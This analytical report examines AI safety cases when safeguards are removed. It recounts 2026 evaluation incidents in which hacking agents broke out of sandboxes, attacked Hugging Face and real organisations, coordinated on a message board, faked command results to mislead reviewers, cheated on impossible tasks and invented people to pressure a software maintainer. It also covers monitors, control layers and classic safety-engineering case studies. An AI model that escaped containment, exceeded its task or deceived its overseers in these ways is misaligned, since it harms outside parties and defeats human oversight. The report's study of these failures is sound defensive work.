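The argument's best independent evidence concerns whether the agents would stay within their task. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Participation was over 90% among the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

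Most agents understood their instructions. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join what it recognised as malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because that would be social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did.

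Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A persistent agent that cannot succeed honestly and has days to keep trying will explore everything within reach. Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward.

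Anthropic has since tested this explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its task. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The escapes were simulated, but the comparison supports the view that flawed training tasks can produce this behaviour.

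OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The combination may well have been unexpected, but once those conditions were in place, a failure was much likelier than "rare" suggests, because they reinforced one another. Persistent agents given impossible tasks looked for another way and found the shared service, and whatever one agent found reached hundreds of others through the message board. Tens of thousands of agents were running, so even a very small chance that any one of them would find a way out added up to a serious risk.

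### OpenAI's findings about the missing safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI examined what the missing safeguards would have changed:

- **Production prompt and harness.** The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. In a new test, using the production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level.
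- **Automatic reviewer.** It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the recorded runs that OpenAI tried it on.
- **Reasoning monitor.** The version OpenAI had deployed by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI also reports that its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk output in ExploitGym. This is not very informative, because the classifiers should also flag a well-behaved agent that is hacking its assigned target.

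The figure for the prompt and harness is impressive but hard to interpret. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" drop this far, without giving the rate before or after. It doesn't name the model it tested. It had stopped running the internal research model by 25 July, so the result may come from a different one. It is also unclear how a lower tendency per agent would have affected the whole group. A hundredth of the 700 attackers is seven, which might still have been enough, since a single agent found both the credentials and the first way of extracting data from Hugging Face. But with so few agents involved, the message board might never have grown large enough for them to organise an attack.

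OpenAI tested the reviewer on recordings, so the agents could not react to being stopped. A live agent will often try something else when its action is blocked. The agents in this incident also worked hard to make their records misleading. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts, though all those they saw were small and obvious tests. If agents had known that a reviewer was reading their commands, they might have made more serious attempts to mislead it. The reasoning monitor has an advantage because the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

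The monitor's result is also limited because OpenAI expanded and revised its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. Detecting the attack that prompted the changes is much easier than detecting a new one. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised among the other agents. A monitor that flagged every hacking test would also have caught this attack, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

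An alert might not have stopped the attack, either. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, investigated it and let the run continue. An alert "more than a day" before the intrusion could have come as late as 10 July, two days after the agents had reached the internet. Under the procedures OpenAI has since introduced, an alert on 10 July would probably have been enough to stop the attack.

The direction of these findings is believable, since clear boundaries, a second check on risky actions and a monitor probably make some difference. The findings are a good reason to include these safeguards in the next test, but they are much weaker evidence that the test will be safe, because the company responsible for the incident chose what to measure after it knew the outcome. It would be more informative to plant mock escape attempts in a new test without telling reviewers when they will come. Anthropic's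 statement that its released safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents has the same weakness and includes no figures.

### What the independent investigators could and could not see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two days, but it invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

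OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, so the early signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. The effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope. The investigators could not run the internal research model. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the report. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls while drafting.

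The investigators' biggest difficulty was the volume of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied but are not confident they would have noticed.

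The main findings are still probably sound. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The bias they describe would also tend to make the agents look better. Their findings on motives differ somewhat from OpenAI's first account, in which the models were looking for the test's solutions. Most of the agents they analysed seemed to be looking for information about the scorer, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

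The evidence for the safety argument is therefore uneven. Outsiders have confirmed that the agents strayed from their task and knew it. Evidence about OpenAI's containment, its monitoring and the decisions of 27 June and 7 July still comes largely from OpenAI itself. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for its own incidents. METR gets eight weeks, with an option to extend, and may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

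### The tests at the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular

AISI found its incident on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. The institute had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

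AISI had chosen to leave the internet connection open in its test, so no sandbox failed. The test's safety depended mainly on the models' behaviour, but nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors, according to the legal news service Out-Law. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt did identify the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI explains that instructions about what not to do online had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

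At Irregular, the internet connection was open by mistake, although the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. One test also used a fictional company whose name matched a real website, and some models attacked the real site. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, from three incidents, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September after widening its review to 481 million transcripts. OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment.

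| Test | Removed on purpose | Containment | How staff found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Classifiers and other deployment safeguards | Closed, but agents broke through | Alert six days after the intrusion ended |
| AISI's exercise | Classifiers and limits on internet access | Open by choice | Alert three days after the activity began |
| Irregular's tests | Classifiers | Open by mistake | Review about three months after the earliest incident |

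OpenAI and AISI had removed safeguards on purpose, and misconfigured containment caused neither incident. Irregular's tests involved both deliberately removed safeguards and misconfigured containment. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models, including tests unrelated to hacking, it found that models had taken advantage of several misconfigured sandboxes, but it found no compromise of an outside system.

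Deliberate removals and misconfigurations need different remedies. Whoever decided to remove a safeguard can reconsider when a stronger model arrives, as AISI says it should have done. Nobody decides on a misconfiguration, so reviewing decisions won't find it, and staff have to check the connection itself before each test. The combination is the most dangerous, because people agree to remove a safeguard while relying on containment that isn't there. Anthropic could have repeatedly reviewed its decision to switch off the classifiers and still reached the same wrong answer.

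Irregular's open connection was also a latent fault of the kind that a working safeguard hides. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In nearly every run the model stayed inside the simulation, so nothing revealed that it could have left. AISI's figures, by contrast, imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions. The tests differed too much to compare directly, but a low rate in one setting is poor evidence about the rate in another.

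Anthropic's view of its incidents changed within a month. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. At the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The later view fits the evidence better. In all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. An unreleased research model did stop when it reached the same conclusion in a different test.

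Anthropic also conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The claims about monitoring and the model's behaviour therefore added almost no support to the argument above. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished, so little else could keep the model off the internet once the configuration was wrong.

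### Whether capability tests can be made safer

One objection to keeping safeguards on is that they distort these tests. If a developer underestimates how well a model can hack, it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and the consequences could be worse than anything that happened in July. Irregular similarly argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet. A monitor that stops runs whenever it detects something suspicious will also raise many false alarms in a hacking test, so the score will understate the model's ability.

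The objection is right about the classifiers and partly right about internet access, but it doesn't justify leaving the other safeguards off. While the classifiers are off, testers can strengthen other layers, and Anthropic has drawn up rules for doing so. The environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers also confirm that each task can be solved. The prompt sets out what the model may attack and phrases limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access could be false. A monitor given the scope of the exercise follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

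Almost none of this limits how well a model can attack its assigned target. The monitor could still stop some legitimate runs, but staff can review and repeat those. If a test needs material from the internet, testers can often allow only specific connections. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations, so its work did not generally require the open connection.

The extra layers take time, and testers have little of it. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations before a model's release. Skipping the network check or the live monitor is convenient mainly because it saves time and effort. That saving looks small compared with the consequences of the incidents. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and by 31 August both internal and external tests were running again with the new measures.

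Cotra doubts that this will be enough for long. She told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they still want to cheat, will look hard for the remaining holes. She would rather developers train models that are not motivated to cheat, under common minimum standards. Her objection is a good reason for the safety case for these tests to expire with each stronger model. Better training would help, but it can't replace containment during the tests, because developers often run them on unfinished models whose behaviour they don't yet know.

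## Tracing a removal through the safety argument

Before a team can reopen a safety case after a change, it has to find out which claims the change affects, which engineers call change-impact analysis. These claims can be about parts of the system other than the removed safeguard. For instance, turning off the coding agent's approval prompts weakens the evidence about the classifier, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

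### Kelly and McDermid's method

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001), found that safety engineers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce struggled to tell which changes mattered and to follow their indirect effects. Many safety cases left their assumptions unwritten, so assessing a change took detective work. Kelly and McDermid's solution was to trace each change through a GSN tree in five steps:

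1. Recognise the challenge. Somebody notices that the real world no longer matches the safety case, perhaps because of a redesign, a new regulation or a part that fails more often than predicted.
2. Locate it in the tree. The engineer puts a cross over each piece of evidence, context item or top-level requirement that the change directly contradicts.
3. Follow the effects up, down and sideways to find the other claims that the change might damage.
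4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Repair it from the highest damaged claim downwards, until every claim rests on valid evidence again.

Noticing that a safeguard has been removed can be hard. Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer in British train cabs that warns drivers of danger. If it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption that they respond to it becomes false even though the buzzer still works. Engineers who click "approve" without reading have removed human approval in much the same way, and the removal won't appear as a change to a settings file.

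In the third step, a challenge to a claim or a piece of evidence can affect the claims that item supports, whatever supports the item, and its link to the context. A challenge to a context item or an assumption can affect the claim it is attached to and everything below that claim. These rules identify everything the change could damage. The actual damage is usually much smaller, so an engineer has to check each item. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording why each unaffected item is unaffected. When the removal is for convenience, a reviewer should probably read those notes first, because the people who want the safeguard gone have an incentive to declare items unaffected.

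To repair the argument, the engineer can weaken a claim, restrict the context in which it holds, find new evidence or change the design. Any repair is also a change that may damage another part of the argument, so it has to go through the same steps.

Kelly and McDermid's main example is a nuclear reactor's control system, which must respond within five seconds. Two kinds of evidence support the claim that it does. An analysis of the program code put the slowest possible response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in timing tests was 2.4 seconds. Then somebody finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The 2.7-second figure loses its support, which calls the five-second claim into question. That claim survives for now because the tests still support it with a wide margin. The engineer could stop there, but the argument would be weaker, since tests can miss the slowest path through a program.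 The better repair is to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the new figure is 2.9 seconds, the engineer updates the 2.7-second claim and leaves the five-second claim unchanged.

The margin between 2.9 and five seconds absorbs the change, and Kelly and McDermid compare such margins to a car's crumple zone. Removing a safeguard for convenience often reduces such a margin, and the safety case should then show the smaller margin.

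The method can follow only the links that somebody has drawn. A GSN tree normally doesn't show when one test result depends on another, so the company also needs something like the dependency map of its safeguards.

### Flagging old evidence automatically

Software can do the clerical part of the tracing. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes attaching to each piece of evidence a list of its inputs and their versions. If a test used version 1.0 of a design and the current design is version 1.1, the software marks the test as suspect. Programmers' build tools have long used the same method to decide which files need recompiling. If the records also showed how each input was produced, the software could catch indirect effects, such as a fault tree that relies on an old reliability test.

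To catch removals, the list should include the safeguard settings. If the company recorded that its break-out tests of the sandbox ran under version 12 of the settings file, with approval prompts on, turning the prompts off would create version 13, and the check would flag those tests. However, the check flags important and trivial differences alike, and it can't detect that the engineers have stopped reading the prompts. Jaradat and his co-authors had not yet implemented or tested the idea when they published it.

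### How much worse a part may get

Some changes are small enough to leave the safety argument valid, and sensitivity analysis measures how small they must be. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat start from a fault tree and calculate how far the failure probability of each part can rise before the top claim becomes false. Their example is a hypothetical braking computer for an aircraft. Loss of the braking commands must occur on fewer than 3.3 flights per 100,000, and the current estimate is 0.15 per 100,000.

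| Part that gets worse | Failure probability now | Highest that still meets the target | Increase allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that checks both channels | 0.00008% | 0.0032% | 40-fold |
| Electronics of one channel | 0.015% | 14.5% | 970-fold |
| Power supply of one channel | 0.0068% | 14.5% | 2,100-fold |
| Power supplies of both channels | 0.0068% | 0.55% | 80-fold |

The monitor can cause the loss of braking commands by itself, so its reliability can fall relatively little before the safety argument no longer holds. The reliability of one channel's electronics can fall much further, because the other channel takes over when they fail.

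The last row follows from the same fault tree and matters because managers tend to replace a part everywhere at once. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate (2017) imagine that senior management wants a different model of power supply in both channels. A model that fails on 0.5% of flights still meets the target, but one that fails on 0.6% does not. If only one supply changed, it could fail far more often than that and the target would still be met. After an acceptable change, Jaradat and Bate recalculate the remaining margins for every part, so that the next person doesn't rely on a margin that an earlier change has already used.

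Jaradat and colleagues attach each limit to the relevant claim as a "safety contract". A typical contract assumes that only the named part gets worse, that it still fails independently of the others, and that the logic of the fault tree stays the same. Removing a safeguard often breaks at least one of these assumptions. For example, loosening a classifier changes which commands reach the sandbox, which may change the sandbox's miss rate too.

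### Removals as defeaters

Tracing shows which claims may no longer hold, but not what is wrong with them. To describe what is wrong, safety engineers use the idea of a defeater, borrowed from the philosopher John Pollock. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute based eliminative argumentation, a method for safety cases, on this idea. They hold that confidence in a claim should grow as people identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it.

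Removing human approval from the coding agent produces defeaters of every kind. The claim "Engineers refuse 9 in 10 dangerous commands" is no longer true, because nobody asks them. The sandbox's test results are open to doubt if an engineer was screening commands during the tests. If the company replaces the engineers with a second model and multiplies that model's miss rate by the classifier's to get a combined rate, the inference is open to doubt because both may miss the same commands.

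Writing defeaters down also lets the team check when it has finished, because each one needs an answer, such as a new test, or a named person who accepts the remaining doubt. It isn't enough to write "We considered the impact on the sandbox." If the sandbox tests ran with approval on, the team could answer the defeater by repeating them with approval off and recording that it did so.

### The coding agent without human approval

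The version of the example in which the sandbox lets out 1 dangerous command in 100 is the more instructive one, because the safety case then depends on the engineers. Its argument looks like this, leaving out log review:

```
G1  Probability of serious damage in six months is below 0.1%
 |    C1 (context)     Model version, users, code, safeguard settings
 |    A1 (assumption)  The safeguards miss independently
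 |
 +-- S1 (strategy)  Multiply dangerous commands by each miss rate
      |
      +-- G2  The agent proposes at most 20 dangerous commands
      |    +-- Sn1  Tests with tempting tasks
      |
      +-- G3  The classifier misses at most 1 in 100
      |    +-- Sn2  Trial on labelled commands
      |    +-- Sn3  Record of commands that engineers refused
      |
      +-- G4  Engineers refuse at least 9 in 10
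      |    +-- Sn4  Exercises with planted commands
      |
      +-- G5  The sandbox lets out at most 1 in 100
           +-- Sn5  Break-out attempts by a test team
```

The calculated risk is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, so any one figure can get five times worse before G1 fails. Removing approval makes the engineers' miss rate ten times worse, so the company can't switch the prompts off without making other changes.

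The removal contradicts C1, which lists the safeguard settings. C1 applies to the whole tree, so every item in the tree is suspect until someone checks it.

| Item | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| G4, Sn4 | Nobody asks the engineers any more | Delete both |
| Sn3 | No new refusals will arrive, so the record goes out of date | Find another running check |
| Sn1 | In the tests, a refusal often ended the task early | Repeat with approval off |
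| Sn5 | An engineer screened the test team's commands first | Repeat with approval off |
| Sn2 | The trial ran the classifier alone | Unaffected; record why |
| A1 | A replacement for the engineers may miss what the classifier misses | Test them together |

An assumption that isn't in the tree has also become false. While the agent needed approvals, somebody had to be at a desk whenever it did anything risky. Without approvals, engineers can leave it running overnight. Suppose the repeated tests confirm the old rates but overnight work doubles the number of dangerous commands to 40. The risk is then 0.2% if the agent works only during the day and 0.4% if it also works at night, and G1 is false in both cases.

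The company could repair G1 by raising the limit, but that would change its safety standard to save people some clicking. Tightening the sandbox until it lets out only 1 in 1,000 would be better, and would bring the daytime risk back to 0.02%. Suppose this would take months, so the company proposes a reviewer model in place of the engineers as a compensating measure.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for its own automatic reviewer is a poor guide here, because it came from a general set of cases, and this reviewer will see only the commands the classifier has already missed. In the company's labelled trial, the classifier missed 50 of 5,000 dangerous commands. When staff ran those 50 through the reviewer, it missed 15, or 30%. The risk is therefore 0.06% by day and 0.12% with overnight work. With only 50 cases, the reviewer's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 44%, which would make the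 daytime risk 0.09%.

The company can therefore replace the engineers only if it also restricts the context. Its new top claim reads: *over a six-month deployment in which a reviewer model replaces human approval and the agent runs only in working hours, the probability that it seriously damages any computer system, inside or outside the company, is below 0.1%.* The reviewer's blocks replace the engineers' refusals as an ongoing check on the classifier. The company also needs to trace this repair through the argument. If debug mode also turns off the reviewer, for example, the new claim has the same weakness as the old one.

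The new argument is valid but more fragile. Any one figure can now get only about 1.7 times worse before the argument fails, down from five times. The old safety case would still have held if a manager had loosened the classifier from 1 miss in 100 to 1 in 50, but the new one would not.

Reopening Sn4 might also show that the engineers do no better than Anthropic's testers did. If so, the old safety case was already wrong, and the reviewer is an improvement. The trace is useful both to managers who want to drop a safeguard and to staff who want to keep it.

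### Boeing's change to an automatic control

The Boeing 737 MAX had a control called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only if the wing was at a steep angle to the airflow and the g-force was high, a rare combination that occurs in tight high-speed turns. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where the g-force isn't high. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees.

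In October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from a single angle sensor set off MCAS repeatedly in ordinary flight. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. With the g-force condition in place, a false angle reading alone would not have set off MCAS.

Tracing the dropped condition would have led to at least three claims. The first was that MCAS needed two different kinds of measurement to agree, when it now needed only one sensor. The second was that an unwanted activation would be mild, which rested on the 0.6-degree limit. The third was Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the simulator tests behind this assumption had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor would set off.

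Boeing did reassess some of the hazards of the low-speed version. But the Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the regulator still used the old limit of 0.6 degrees. The same year, an international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing's certification documents never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. Without a single argument that covered the trigger, the size of the movement and the pilots' response, nobody could trace how a change in one affected the others.

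Boeing dropped the condition out of necessity rather than convenience, because MCAS could not have done its new job with it in place. But a change damages the same claims whether or not it is needed. A good reason may even make the damage easier to miss, since people concentrate on whether the new function works.

### Ariane 5 and the forgotten reason

The removal behind the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket was much closer to convenience. The rocket's navigation units ran software from its predecessor, Ariane 4, that converted seven values into a smaller number format. A value too large for that format would cause an error. The designers protected four of the conversions but left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

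That reasoning held for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. On its first flight, in June 1996, one of the unprotected values became too large within 40 seconds. The calculation that used this value had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The failure shut down the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, the main unit, which was running the same software. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

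In this case, the safeguard had been missing for years when the context changed. By Kelly and McDermid's rules, a new trajectory should put in doubt every claim that depends on the old one, but somebody has to know that the claims depend on it. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found no justification in the code for the missing protection. The reasoning was recorded in so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the navigation units.

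A list of inputs in the style of Jaradat and his co-authors would have alerted engineers to the problem if it had included "Ariane 4 trajectory". But the trajectory might well not have been on the list, because the inquiry found no sign that anybody had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected values. Engineers could have run a more reliable check by feeding a simulated Ariane 5 flight into a real navigation unit, which would have exposed the error on the ground.

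A company that removes a safeguard should therefore write down the condition that makes the removal acceptable, next to the claim that the removal affects. Two years later, an engineer who wants to schedule overnight jobs can read "Approval is off because the agent runs only in working hours" and see that those jobs would break the condition.

### What safety engineers do in practice

The best evidence on ordinary practice is *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016). It had 97 valid responses from people in 28 countries and 16 fields, who together worked with 47 safety standards. Respondents most often analysed the impact of changes entirely by hand. Their most common complaint was a lack of good software for this, and nobody reported a commercial tool that covered every kind of evidence. De la Vara and colleagues also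 concluded that companies should probably manage changes to their safety cases better. People who answer a survey on this subject are presumably more interested in it than most, so average practice may be worse.

Automation hasn't yet solved the problem. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review, finds that the work in industry is still manual, expensive and prone to error. The published methods cover only a few kinds of change and do little to quantify the effects. They also err on the side of caution, flagging more items than a change affects. ExplicitCase, a tool built by the German research institute fortiss, applies Kelly and McDermid's rules in this cautious way and leaves an engineer to review each result.

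A tool should err toward over-flagging, but if most flags turn out not to matter, engineers will start to dismiss them the way they approve prompts. Keeping the context narrow helps. In the coding agent's tree, C1 lumps together the model version, the users, the code and every safeguard setting, so a change to any of them flags everything. If the company attached each setting only to the claims that depend on it, a change to approval would not flag the labelled trial.

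### Safety cases that update as the system runs

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed a more ambitious approach, "dynamic safety cases", in which monitoring of the running system continually tests the assumptions and evidence, so that the argument can change during the system's life. They were thinking of fields such as aviation, where a safety case made before operation can gradually stop matching how people use the system.

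Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, using two tools from self-driving cars. One is an argument written in a form that software can check for consistency. The other is a set of safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the system flags the claim, and people decide what to do about it. The researchers demonstrate the method on a template for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Revising the safety case is only partly automatic, and they acknowledge that it doesn't make the original argument correct.

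For removals, the most useful indicators would probably show whether a safeguard is doing anything. The example company could measure how many commands engineers review each day and how long they spend on each. If the number falls to zero, somebody has turned the prompts off, and if the average time falls to half a second, the engineers have stopped reading. These measurements would reveal informal removals that don't show up in settings files.

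The system should also treat a claim as unsupported when the data behind it stop arriving. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the logging was off too, an indicator that counted dangerous requests would have received no data. If the system had counted that as zero dangerous requests, the safety case would have looked stronger.

### Whether AI safety arguments are too informal to trace

All these methods were developed for systems with specifications, fault trees and failure rates, and one could object that arguments about AI have nothing comparable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies "are not in the business of making structured, standardized claims about risk" that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. If the argument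 is largely expert judgement, it isn't obvious what there is to trace.

But tracing requires only a record of what each claim depends on, and the claims can be entirely qualitative. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report already has something like this for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Claims 2 to 4 cover how likely and how harmful misalignment is. Claims 5 and 6 are that staff and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. If Anthropic dropped part of its internal monitoring, a reviewer could start at Claims 5 and 6 and trace the effects from there.

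The objection is stronger against sensitivity analysis. Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from one kind of undetected misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Nobody can calculate how much monitoring Anthropic could drop before "somewhat likely" becomes false. A developer can still say in words which finding would change its mind, which would be roughly equivalent to the limits in Jaradat and colleagues' contracts. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models partly did this. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope.

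It's easier to misjudge which claim matters most when the argument is informal. Everyone can see what the classifier contributes to the coding agent's calculation. But when eight claims are all meant to support "the risk is low", some may add almost no support, and a reader can't tell which from their order or length.

### When limited capability carries the argument

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate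 for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers might give the safeguards more credit after a longer investigation. But if the reviewers are right, Claim 1 provides most of the support for the conclusion, and Claims 5 and 6 add little.

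Removing a safeguard would then damage the argument less than the argument's length suggests. By the same reasoning, the argument could still fail if Anthropic kept every safeguard but trained a stronger model. A new model version changes the context, and the claim about limited capability is the first that could become false. A company that reviewed its safety case only when somebody removed a safeguard would miss this. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

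The evidence for limited capability can also be thin, as it was in Anthropic's argument about automated research, a separate risk. By February 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer show the limits of their ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore based its judgement of capability, and so of risk, primarily on a survey of 16 employees. A trace from the top claim would lead to those employees' opinions. If a few of them changed their minds, the conclusion could change even if every model and safeguard stayed the same.

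Six months later, the margin had shrunk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk.

When a safety case rests on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, monitoring only adds extra margin, and the case for dropping it to save money can look excellent. But the next model's safety case may depend on that monitoring. A developer that has switched it off will then have no recent record of how well it works, no staff used to its alerts, and perhaps only a few weeks to test it before the planned release.

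## How nuclear power, aviation and process plants run with a safeguard out

Tracing a removal through a safety case shows a company which claims no longer hold. Someone then has to decide whether the system may keep running in the meantime, and for how long. Operators of reactors, airliners and chemical plants make this decision routinely, because pumps need maintenance, sensors break, and stopping for every fault would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. Their regulators have written rules for it.

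### Time limits at nuclear plants

The licence of an American nuclear plant includes *limiting conditions for operation*, which name the equipment that has to work while the reactor runs. If the operator takes some of it out for maintenance, or it fails, the operator has a fixed period to restore it, called the allowed outage time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now usually calls this the completion time. If the equipment is still out when the period ends, the operator has to shut the reactor down.

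A typical reactor has two emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling pumps if the grid fails. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, the operator may run for three days with one generator out, and some plants are allowed longer. Staff must check the plant's connections to the grid within an hour and every eight hours after that. Within a day, they must either confirm that the other generator doesn't have the same fault or start it to show it runs. If both generators are out, the limit is two hours.

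Checking the second generator can reveal a latent fault or a common cause of failure, such as a part that has worn out in both generators. The operator has to do this check when the plant starts to depend on that generator, and can't rely on last month's test.

Time limits can also depend on the state of other systems. An NRC table covers cases in which both halves of a duplicated system are out, and the limit for several of them is 24 hours. Some of the table's limits apply only if staff verify that a different system is working.

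### The arithmetic of an outage

Engineers measure the added risk of an outage with a simple formula:

added risk = (core-damage frequency during the outage − normal frequency) × duration

Core damage means the fuel overheats badly enough to be ruined, and core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per year. Suppose the frequency is normally 1 in 100,000 per year and rises to 5 in 100,000 while a pump is out of service for seven days. The added risk is 4/100,000 × 7/365, or about 8 in 10 million.

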